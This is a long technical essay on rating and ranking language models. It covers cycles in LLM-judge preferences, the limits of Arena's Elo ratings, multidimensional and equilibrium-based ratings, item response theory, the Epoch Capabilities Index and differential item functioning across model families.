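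Only a minority of these cases are cycles. The count also includes triples where the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, as would happen if small differences added up. Without the tie band, almost only strict cycles remain, and GPT-4 Turbo produced them on 2.9% of instructions for the three near-equal models. A judge tossing a coin for each pair would produce them 25% of the time.

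GPT-3.5 Turbo also produced few strict cycles, but it was a poor judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of the instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as one toward long answers, determined the results once both orders were averaged. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so a lack of cycles is weak evidence of accuracy.

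The order of the answers also accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistencies. For the three near-equal models, swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts on 217 instructions, and only one of these was inconsistent. Of the remaining 590 or so, 67 were inconsistent. When the team asked the judge to reason before choosing, its verdicts depended less on the order, but the inconsistent cases rose from 68 to 153.

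Both judges date from 2023, but the problem hasn't clearly gone away with later ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences between paragraph-length answers, reports strict cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes research on judges as showing that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and gets worse with weaker judges.

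Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *ELSPR*, where 68% of the answers judged by Qwen2.5-Max fall in inconsistent groups. They draw an arrow from each losing answer to the winner, and arrows both ways for a tie. A group is inconsistent if one can follow arrows from any answer to any other and at least one pair isn't tied. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C, all three answers count toward the 68%. A few ties can join many answers into one group, so this figure is not comparable with the rates above. The team also trained a smaller judge on verdicts with the inconsistent ones removed. This cut the share of answers it placed in inconsistent groups from 64% to 51%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6%.

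Inconsistencies on single instructions mostly disappear when results are averaged. Xu and colleagues found no strict cycle among their 20 models across all instructions. One cycle appeared when they kept only a single verdict per instruction, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### Ratings that depend on the opponents

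Even without strict cycles, a model's rating depends on its opponents when the gaps between models aren't additive. AlpacaEval compares every model with a single baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and ranks them by win rate. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% had the same place in any two rankings. Sampling noise must have caused some of these changes, since a tiny change in win rate can swap two neighboring models.

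In one example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%, a difference of 33 rating points. The comparisons used only about 800 instructions, so some of that difference could be noise.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, where every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. With both methods corrected for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. Kendall's correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means the number of pairs ordered differently from Arena's ranking fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. A new model in a 20-model table then needs 19 match-ups instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduce this to about five by repeatedly choosing an opponent close to the new model's current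 rating, which worked almost as well.

A round robin prevents any single opponent from deciding the ranking, but it doesn't remove cycles. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the log-odds aren't additive, different schedules lead to different final ratings, even with unlimited games. In the example with coding, writing and medicine, suppose A meets B and B meets C, but A never meets C. The ratings settle with A 120 points above B and 241 above C, which predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but the true figure is 33%. If instead A and B never meet, B comes first and A last.

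Arena's uneven schedule also changes over time because the site adjusts how often each model appears as models come and go (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

### Looking for cycles in human votes

People's votes offer less evidence of cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined an early set of Arena votes and found that GPT-4 beat every other model in the paper's selection, even though the win rates violated stricter conditions such as strong transitivity. However, a single order is easiest to find when one model is clearly ahead, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Bakshi and colleagues compared direct and indirect votes and found that gaps between unrelated models add up well on average, which makes large, widespread cycles among those models unlikely.

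Finding small cycles takes many direct votes, because indirect votes can't show whether preferences form a cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) searched 57,477 Arena battles for cyclic patterns. After dropping ties and every pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes, it had 74 pairs among 32 models, with about 200 votes per pair. With that many votes, a win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so only preferences equivalent to a gap of roughly 50 rating points or more can be distinguished from noise. Even a real cyclic pattern wouldn't mean that any individual voter was inconsistent, because pooling prompts and voters can itself create cycles, as the paper notes.

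Near-equal models also form cycles by chance. If three models are exactly equal, the majorities in a sample of votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten equal models make 120 triples, about 30 of which would look cyclic.

Real cycles may be common at the frontier too, but small. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers voters who each rank the options in a random order. The chance of at least one majority cycle is then at least

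1 − (17/18)^(n/3)

with n/3 rounded down. For 50 models this is 60%, and it approaches certainty as n grows. Real voters agree far more than that about strong and weak models, but their views on near-equal models may be closer to random. With many such voters every majority would be close to 50%, so a cycle would make the order arbitrary but hardly affect predicted win rates.

### Do cycles fade at the top?

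Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that in most games people enjoy, there is little cycling among the weakest players, more among average players, and little again among the strongest. Average players have many styles, each with its own counter, but fewer styles work near perfect play.

They tested this on board games such as Connect Four and on StarCraft II, a video game. For most games they created about 1,000 computer players by varying a search program's random seed and how far it looked ahead, and added programs that tried to lose. Then they found the mixture of players that no opponent could beat on average, set the players in that mixture aside as one cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. Large clusters indicate many cycles. The clusters were largest at medium skill and smaller among the weakest and strongest players.

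Human games have given similar results. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used databases of over a billion online games and found the most cycles at ratings of 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) also reports a peak in the middle of the rating range for Chinese chess. But Sanjaya and colleagues compared rating bands, not individual players, and used Elo's prediction for any two bands that had never played each other. Elo's predictions can't contain cycles, so bands with few games at either end of the range will tend to show fewer cycles.

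Noise can produce the same shape. A player in the middle of the ranking has close rivals above and below, whereas the best player has them only below, so chance creates more cycles in the middle. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) points out that Czarnecki and colleagues' method also classified an artificial Elo game with added noise as a spinning top.

The spinning top is compatible with what Xu and colleagues found about judges, because they compared close models with well-separated ones, while the game studies compared levels of skill. Models at the frontier are both close together and highly skilled, so Xu and colleagues' finding suggests more cycles among them and the spinning top suggests fewer. A proper test would compare triples that have equal gaps between models but sit at different skill levels. The near-equal triple in the table above came from well below the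 top, with win rates of 22% to 27% against GPT-4 Turbo.

The narrow top may not carry over to chatbots. Board games have perfect play, and no equivalent is known for open-ended requests. Czarnecki and colleagues also found an exception in Blotto, a game in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Its clusters keep growing with skill, because strong players have to mix many different ways of dividing their troops. Raman and colleagues describe developers splitting their investment among coding, writing and other capabilities, which may resemble Blotto more than chess.

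### More than one number per model

A rating system can represent cycles if each competitor gets more numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo adds two, u and v, to the ordinary rating r:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + u(A)v(B) − u(B)v(A)

Bertrand and colleagues' disc decomposition drops r and keeps only u and v. Either version can describe the cycle exactly. Every step has odds of 2:1, so the formula has to give ln 2 = 0.693 each time. In multidimensional Elo, all three models have the same r, and these values of u and v work in both systems:

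| Model | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.895 | 0 |
| B | −0.447 | 0.775 |
| C | −0.447 | −0.775 |

- A over B: 0.895 × 0.775 − (−0.447) × 0 = 0.693
- B over C: (−0.447) × (−0.775) − (−0.447) × 0.775 = 0.693
- C over A: (−0.447) × 0 − 0.895 × (−0.775) = 0.693

On a graph, the three models form a triangle around the origin, and each beats the next one counterclockwise. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any such game is cyclic if the competitors' points surround the origin, and that the competitors have a single order if their points all lie to one side of it. When there is a single order, the two numbers can be rewritten as a strength and a consistency. More complicated preferences need a sum of several such pairs of numbers, and at most one pair can describe a single order.

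Balduzzi and colleagues tested multidimensional Elo on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three pairs. Multidimensional Elo predicted the right favorite in all three, with win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. This tests fit more than prediction, because the system used three numbers per program to describe the same 28 win rates it was fitted to.

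Bertrand and colleagues report that real games are mostly transitive but not additive. They fitted u and v to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players, keeping only pairs who had met often. With more than 80 games per pair, every chess player's point fell on one side of the origin, so the fit gave a single order. StarCraft II looked less orderly, even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess result is compatible with the cycles that Sanjaya and colleagues found, which were most common among much weaker players.

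Bertrand and colleagues also hid 20% of the match-ups between computer players in a range of games and predicted them from the rest. Their method beat Elo, especially in cyclic games such as Blotto. In games whose results were pure noise, though, using extra numbers per player made the predictions worse. On Arena's votes, where there was little extra pattern to find, richer rating models predicted no better than Elo.

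For Arena's 427 models, the disc decomposition needs 854 numbers and multidimensional Elo needs 1,281. The numbers beyond one per model depend on differences between a model's results against particular opponents, and Arena averages only about 100 votes per pair. The results are also harder to read. Two numbers per model don't make a ranked list unless the points they define lie on one side of the origin, and readers must calculate which of two models is favored.

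### Copies of a model

When gaps don't add up, a developer can change the ratings by adding copies of a model. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a competitor's Elo rating rises if the pool gains copies of an opponent that it beats. In the cycle of A, B and C, Bradley-Terry rates all three equally. If the pool gains one identical copy of B and all pairs meet equally often, A rises to 29 points above B and C falls to 29 below it. With ten Bs in the pool, each gap is 90 points. C still beats A two-thirds of the time but is now rated 180 points lower than A. Multidimensional Elo has the same weakness because its r averages over opponents.

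If strengths were perfectly additive, copies would change nothing, so the effect on Arena is probably small. Copies are plausible, though, because six of November's top ten models came from one company. Pairwise votes avoid direct vote-splitting. When Bakshi and colleagues had language models choose among three answers, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. The log-odds shifted by 0.10, or about 17 rating points.

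*Deviation Ratings*, by Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, describes a rating method whose scores don't change when someone adds an exact copy of a model. For a plain table of win rates, it matches Nash averaging, an earlier idea from Balduzzi and colleagues. The method finds the mixture of models that no model beats on average, and scores each model by how it does against that mixture. In the three-way cycle, the mixture is a third of each model, and all three get the same score. If someone adds a copy of B, the two copies share B's third and every score stays the same.

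In the full method, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. The third player's reward is higher when the two models' scores on the task are further apart. The program finds an equilibrium, where no player would gain by switching. A model's rating is how much a player's result would change if they switched to that model, so the best possible rating is zero. The method gives little weight to tasks on which the top models are equally good, whereas easy prompts on Arena bring ratings closer together.

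Marris and colleagues applied this to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first, each with its own strengths. Claude was good at writing code, for example, and Gemini at summarizing. The tie is informative, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one model and doesn't know which tasks will matter. The ratings also don't convert into a chance of winning a vote.

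The method needs every model's result on every task, which is why the team used LiveBench. Arena has answers from only two models for each prompt. The method could be applied to Arena's overall win rates for pairs with enough votes, but close races would make the ratings unstable. If one model beats every other, even with 50.1% of the votes, it makes up the whole mixture, and every rating depends only on results against that model. Suppose A and B are nearly tied for the lead, and C wins 45% of its votes against A and 40% against B. C's score is then 45% if A is a few votes ahead and 40% if B is.

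## Rating models against questions of known difficulty

A model's Arena rating depends partly on which rivals it meets and on how well voters can judge the answers. Evaluators can avoid both problems by replacing the rivals with questions that have right answers. They can then use item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics, to place test-takers and questions on one scale of ability and difficulty.

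### The question as opponent

The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a test-taker has ability s and a question has difficulty d, then

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − s))

Rating models against questions uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a question as the opponent. A right answer counts as a win for the model and a wrong answer as a win for the question. On the Elo scale, a model rated 400 points above a question has 10:1 odds of answering it correctly.

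The fit estimates question difficulties and model abilities together, from the record of which models answered which questions correctly, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard. Evaluators can then compare models that took different tests, taking into account that 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one.

The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Real questions differ in this. An ambiguous question separates them poorly, because strong models sometimes miss it and weak ones sometimes guess the expected answer. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a slope α (alpha), known as its discrimination:

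P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(s − d)))

### How much one answer reveals

Under the Rasch model, the information an answer gives about an AI model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is largest when p is 50%. A question that the model answers correctly 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth of that maximum.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information, relative to 50% | Questions needed for a margin of ±10 rating points |
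|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 4,600 |
| 80% | 64% | 7,200 |
| 90% | 36% | 12,900 |
| 98% | 8% | 59,200 |
| 99.5% | 2% | 233,000 |

The top row also shows how many votes Arena needs for the same margin when a model faces opponents of equal strength, because the formula is the same.

Suppose a model improves by 100 rating points. On 100 questions it used to get right half the time, its expected score rises from 50 to 64. On 100 questions it used to get right 98% of the time, its expected score rises only from 98 to 98.9, so one unlucky answer would hide the improvement.

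In the two-parameter model, a question's information is α²p(1 − p), so steep questions are more informative, but only over a narrow range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a similar trade-off in choosing a set of questions. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive near that level and nearly useless elsewhere, while a test with widely varying difficulties works for many models but has few questions suited to each.

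Adaptive testing avoids this problem by choosing questions during the test. The program starts with a question of medium difficulty and estimates the test-taker's ability from the answer. It then picks the unused question that would give the most information at that estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats until the margin of error is small enough. If a question bank covers 2,400 rating points evenly and a model's rating is in the middle, an adaptive test needs fewer than a third as many questions as a random selection. The round robin described earlier, in which a new model meets opponents close to its current rating, uses the same idea.

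Adaptive testing needs hard enough questions to choose from, though. If a model is 400 points above the hardest question in the bank, each answer gives at most a third of the information that a question at the model's level would give, as in a battle between models that far apart.

### Adding difficulty to votes

Prompt difficulty could also enter a model of pairwise votes. Suppose A and B answer the same prompt, each following the Rasch model, and the voter prefers a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise declares a tie. With abilities a and b, the odds of a win for A against a win for B are

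e^(a − d) ÷ e^(b − d) = e^(a − b)

The difficulty cancels out, so it affects only the number of ties. The table shows results for a case where A's ability is 100 points above B's and the leaderboard counts a tie as half a win.

| B answers correctly | A answers correctly | Battles with a winner | Rating gap from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 57% | 51% | 50 |
| 90% | 94% | 15% | 14 |
| 98% | 98.9% | 3% | 3 |

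In this ideal case, leaving out the ties would recover the full 100 points from any row. But if voters guess when both answers are right, their guesses look like real preferences. The fit then needs each prompt's difficulty to estimate how many votes were probably guesses.

Votes alone aren't enough to estimate a prompt's difficulty, because most Arena prompts appear in only one battle. Someone has to label the prompts for difficulty, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. Avelar Menendez and colleagues' prompt-dependent ratings could then use difficulty scores in place of prompt length. The labels may become unreliable for the hardest prompts, where the labeling model may fail to identify what makes a question difficult.

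### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI rates models against whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses the two-parameter formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep when the questions are all about equally hard and shallow when their difficulty varies widely. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, illustrate the effect of slope because both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last row shows the formula's result for the highest capability score in early November 2026.

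| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI is much better than WeirdML at separating a model rated 145 from one rated 150, but it can no longer separate the best models, while WeirdML still can a little.

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model doesn't need to have been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another.

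Suppose a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The log-odds of these scores are 2.2 and −1.4, so the new benchmark is 3.6 units harder. If a weak model scores 50% on the old benchmark and a strong model scores 50% on the new one, the two models are also 3.6 units apart, even though they have no benchmark in common. Arena uses the same reasoning to compare models through shared opponents. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the fit needs several models scored on both benchmarks.

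Arena has to fix only the zero point of its scale, but Epoch AI also has to fix the unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, because the slope differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though the formula can't guarantee that.

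Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before then. Extending that trend gives 168 for early November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range.

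### How certain the index is

In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166, or about three months of progress in either direction. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, was only about a third as wide, partly because GPT-5.1 is close to one of the scale's two anchors. The anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Another reason is that fewer benchmarks still give informative scores for newer models.

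Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that one reason for the change was to allow direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are easy to confuse with Arena's win rates, but they express confidence in the order, not the size of the difference. A model can have a 99% probability of being more capable than another even if it is only slightly better.

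The values also move when Epoch AI adds data. Lee gave Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, and in November Astra was at 169. The change of method doesn't fully explain these shifts, since it moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. A lead of two or three points between editions is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable.

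### The same models on Arena and on the index

The table sets Arena's November ratings beside index values published between September and November.

| Model | Arena rating | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 174 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 | 156 |

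On Arena, the five Claude models are within 3 points of each other, so no predicted win rate among them is above 50.4%. On the index they span 19 points, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI but with a difficulty of 160, Opus 4.6 should score 26% and Fable 5.2 95%.

These gaps are mostly larger than the noise. In the September edition alone, the interval for Opus 4.6 ended below 157 and the one for Fable 5 began above 159. But the index can't separate Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.7, which are a point apart and have intervals that mostly overlap.

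The two scales agree better on models from different companies. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max ranked in that order on Arena's general list in early September, and the index has them in the same order.

The index mostly measures mathematics, coding and science, and Epoch AI leaves out leaderboards with Elo-style ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. A model can get much better at those subjects without getting better at writing a birthday message, so the 19-point difference on the index doesn't mean that Arena's voters missed an equivalent difference in quality. The comparison does rule out the idea that the Claude models are close on Arena because Anthropic stopped making progress.

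### Letting the models write the test

If questions get too easy as models improve, one remedy is to have the models write them. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write mathematics problems for one another. (This is a different Xu from the one who studied cycles in judges' verdicts.) Each model wrote 30 problems across six areas of mathematics. It first wrote a prompt asking for a hard problem, then followed that prompt to produce a problem and its answer, and finally revised the problem to make it harder.

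Every model except the problem's author tried to solve each problem, and a program compared their answers with the author's. If any answer differed from the author's, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem had a single well-defined solution and picked the correct answer from those given. This removed 11 of the 570 problems and left 10,062 attempts. A Rasch fit then gave each model a solving rating and each problem a difficulty. A model's authoring rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of its solving and authoring ratings.

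| Place | Model | Solving | Authoring | Overall (95% interval) | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1624 + 590 = 2214 | 1624 | 1919 (1856–2000) | 1–2 |
| 2 | GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 (1798–1975) | 1–3 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 (1675–1807) | 2–6 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 (1622–1740) | 3–8 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1944 | 1401 | 1673 (1620–1732) | 3–8 |

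In the top row, Gemini 3.1 Pro's solving rating of 2214 is 590 points above its authoring rating. For GPT-5.4 the difference is 795 points. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems. That result depends on weighting the two roles equally, and the solving column is more useful to someone who wants a model to solve problems.

The solving ratings are well spread out. The best solver is 343 points above the tenth best, so it should solve 88% of the problems that the tenth solves half the time. But the overall ratings are imprecise, with margins of about ±70 points at the top. Each model has five possible ranks on average, and the one ranked eighth could be anywhere from 4th to 12th. Reducing the margins to Arena's ±10 would take about 50 times as many problems.

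On 39% of the problems, every solver was correct, so those problems can't help rank the solvers. In a separate test with four strong authors, solvers got 5% of the problems wrong when the authors wrote them in one step and 25% when the authors used the full three-step procedure. By the p(1 − p) formula, each attempt at the three-step problems is almost four times as informative.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the test gets harder as better models join. They treated Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as newcomers and looked at the three best solvers among the other models. At least one of the three failed on 27.6% of the newcomers' problems, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. This is good evidence that strong models write harder problems, although it covers only one generation of newcomers. We don't yet know whether the next generation can write problems that it can't easily solve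 itself.

### Where the questions run out

A fixed set of questions gives less reliable estimates when models score very low or very high. Few models score well on the newest benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes their estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty too high. On old benchmarks, the best models score close to 100%, and a perfect score would imply unlimited ability. Epoch AI therefore treats scores above 99.9% as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, 99.9% corresponds to a capability of 178 and 99% to 167. Including other benchmarks reduces the effect, but Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cap still influences the index.

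A benchmark's scoring can stop separating the top models before they have solved all its questions. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) rescored eight benchmarks for AI agents. The top ten on ALE-Bench, a benchmark of programming contests, had different contest scores but tied when Hu graded them only against the median human. In a rerun of another benchmark, models that tied on pass or fail differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests didn't measure. Hu recommends graded credit, such as points for how fast a program runs, rather than ever harder pass marks. Graded credit works only for tasks where something besides success can be measured.

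The answers also have to be checkable. Chatbot Arena asked for votes because some requests, such as one for tactful advice, have no checkable answer, and a difficulty scale doesn't help with those. Even in mathematics, checking gets harder at the frontier. GPT-5.4 was both the referee of MathDuels and its best solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same decision about whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, which is reassuring, but it was the second-best solver. If a problem's author and all the solvers make the same mistake, the problem never reaches the referee. Human-made benchmarks have errors too. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had recently reviewed and reached a verdict on four, and found three of them flawed.

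Leaked questions cause a less obvious error by making other benchmarks look harder than they are. In the earlier example, a model scored 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, which made the new one 3.6 units harder. If the model had been trained on some of the old questions and would otherwise have scored 80%, the true difference would be 2.8 units. The fit doesn't correct for the inflated score, so it overestimates the new benchmark's difficulty and the ratings of models tested only on that benchmark. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

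A high score on the index doesn't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

### More than one ability

Like an Arena rating, the index gives each model a single number. This works well across the whole range of models. Epoch AI found that the typical benchmark correlates at 0.90 with the index, though the figure is higher because the index includes those benchmarks.

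Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles general capability. The second is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and completing long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

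A small second dimension can still matter a lot at the frontier, because the strong correlations come largely from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose math and coding skill both rise by 14 points a year, and each model also deviates from the trend by about 3 points in each skill, independently. The correlation between the two skills is 0.94 among models released over three years, but 0.10 among models released in the same three months. A single number would therefore describe progress over the years very well but describe the differences among current leading models badly.

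Lee's figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index from math or software benchmarks alone. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. Whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is better depends on the kind of work. Astra scored 170 in math and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Multidimensional item response models give each test-taker several abilities. Researchers outside Epoch AI have extended the index in this way to four skills, and added human groups, from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers. A single scale can't accommodate both humans and models, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. In the extended version,

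expected score = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + e^(−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ − d)))

where s₁ to s₄ are the test-taker's skills, the weights w show how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and the floor is the score from pure guessing. A strong skill can make up for a weak one.

The researchers named the four skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In summer 2026, the best models were above every human group in science, partly because these tests reward broad recall so much. In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. In agentic work, they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist.

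The extra skills are hard to estimate. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of four skills. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and to bias the fit toward rating each new model above its predecessor in the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The bias toward newer models is reasonable for filling gaps in the data, but it makes the result less useful for deciding whether a new model is better than the last one.

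## Checking that a scale means the same at every level

A school can compare two pupils' test scores fairly only if the test measures the same thing for both. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance, and they check it before comparing pupils from different backgrounds, grades or levels of ability. Ratings of language models need similar checks, because a 50-point gap should mean the same thing whichever companies made the models and whether the models are weak or strong.

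### Questions that favor one group

Suppose boys and girls with equal ability in mathematics have different chances of solving a question about baseball. This is differential item functioning, or DIF. A difference between the groups' average scores isn't DIF, because the comparison involves only test-takers of equal ability. In the Rasch model, DIF amounts to an extra term:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + δ

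Here δ (delta) is the group's advantage on that one question, beyond its general ability. Without DIF, δ is zero.

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) called the search for differential item functioning (DIF) between families of models "still nascent". Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, have since looked for it on HarmBench, a set of about 400 requests that a safe model should refuse. They sorted 81 models into three bands by how reliably they refused, then compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's inside each band. On 13 requests, equally cautious models from the two companies behaved differently.

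All but one of these differences vanished when the team separately scored direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The single score had probably mixed several abilities, since reproducing a copyrighted text depends largely on what a model has memorized. But the separate scores came from the same requests that the team was testing, so they could also have hidden real differences between the companies. It is hard to tell with only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

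DIF matters most when two models are nearly tied. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied open-weight models from five families, including Qwen and Llama. They used half of the models to find the questions with the most DIF. They then dropped half of the questions on that basis, keeping the balance of subjects and difficulty the same, and rescored the other models. The table shows how often two models from different families swapped ranks when their original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

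| Benchmark | Changed places, high-DIF questions dropped | Changed places, random questions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47% | 19% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42% | 25% |
| MMLU | 41% | 16% |
| HellaSwag | 31% | 11% |
| WinoGrande | 34% | 35% |

If 50% of pairs changed places, the original order would not predict the new one. But across all pairs of models from different families, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed places, so the overall ranking was stable. Models from the same family also changed places more often than chance would explain, so family differences account for only part of the effect. No family gained on every benchmark. The remaining questions aren't necessarily a better test, because some of the DIF may reflect real skills.

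Models with nearly equal total scores can have different strengths. In *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), two models with 70 billion parameters differed by only seven correct answers on 5,761 questions, but one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction.

Translation changes difficulty too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English questions with their translations and found significant DIF in 48% of the questions on MGSM, a grade-school math test, and 32% on MMLU. The average shifts in difficulty were 1.14 and 1.50 log-odds units, or about 200 and 260 rating points.

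On Arena, the corresponding test would add a term for each model's family and estimate it separately for each kind of prompt:

log-odds of A over B = a − b + δ(A's family) − δ(B's family)

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) has to compare kinds of prompt, because most single prompts appear in only one battle. If one family of models wins 55% of coding battles against equally rated models from another, it has a 35-point advantage on coding. It takes about 380 votes to shrink the margin of error to the size of that lead. The family must then do worse than its rating predicts on other prompts. Raman and colleagues found consistent strengths of this sort in some developers' models, such as Cohere's in creative writing, and these are examples of DIF.

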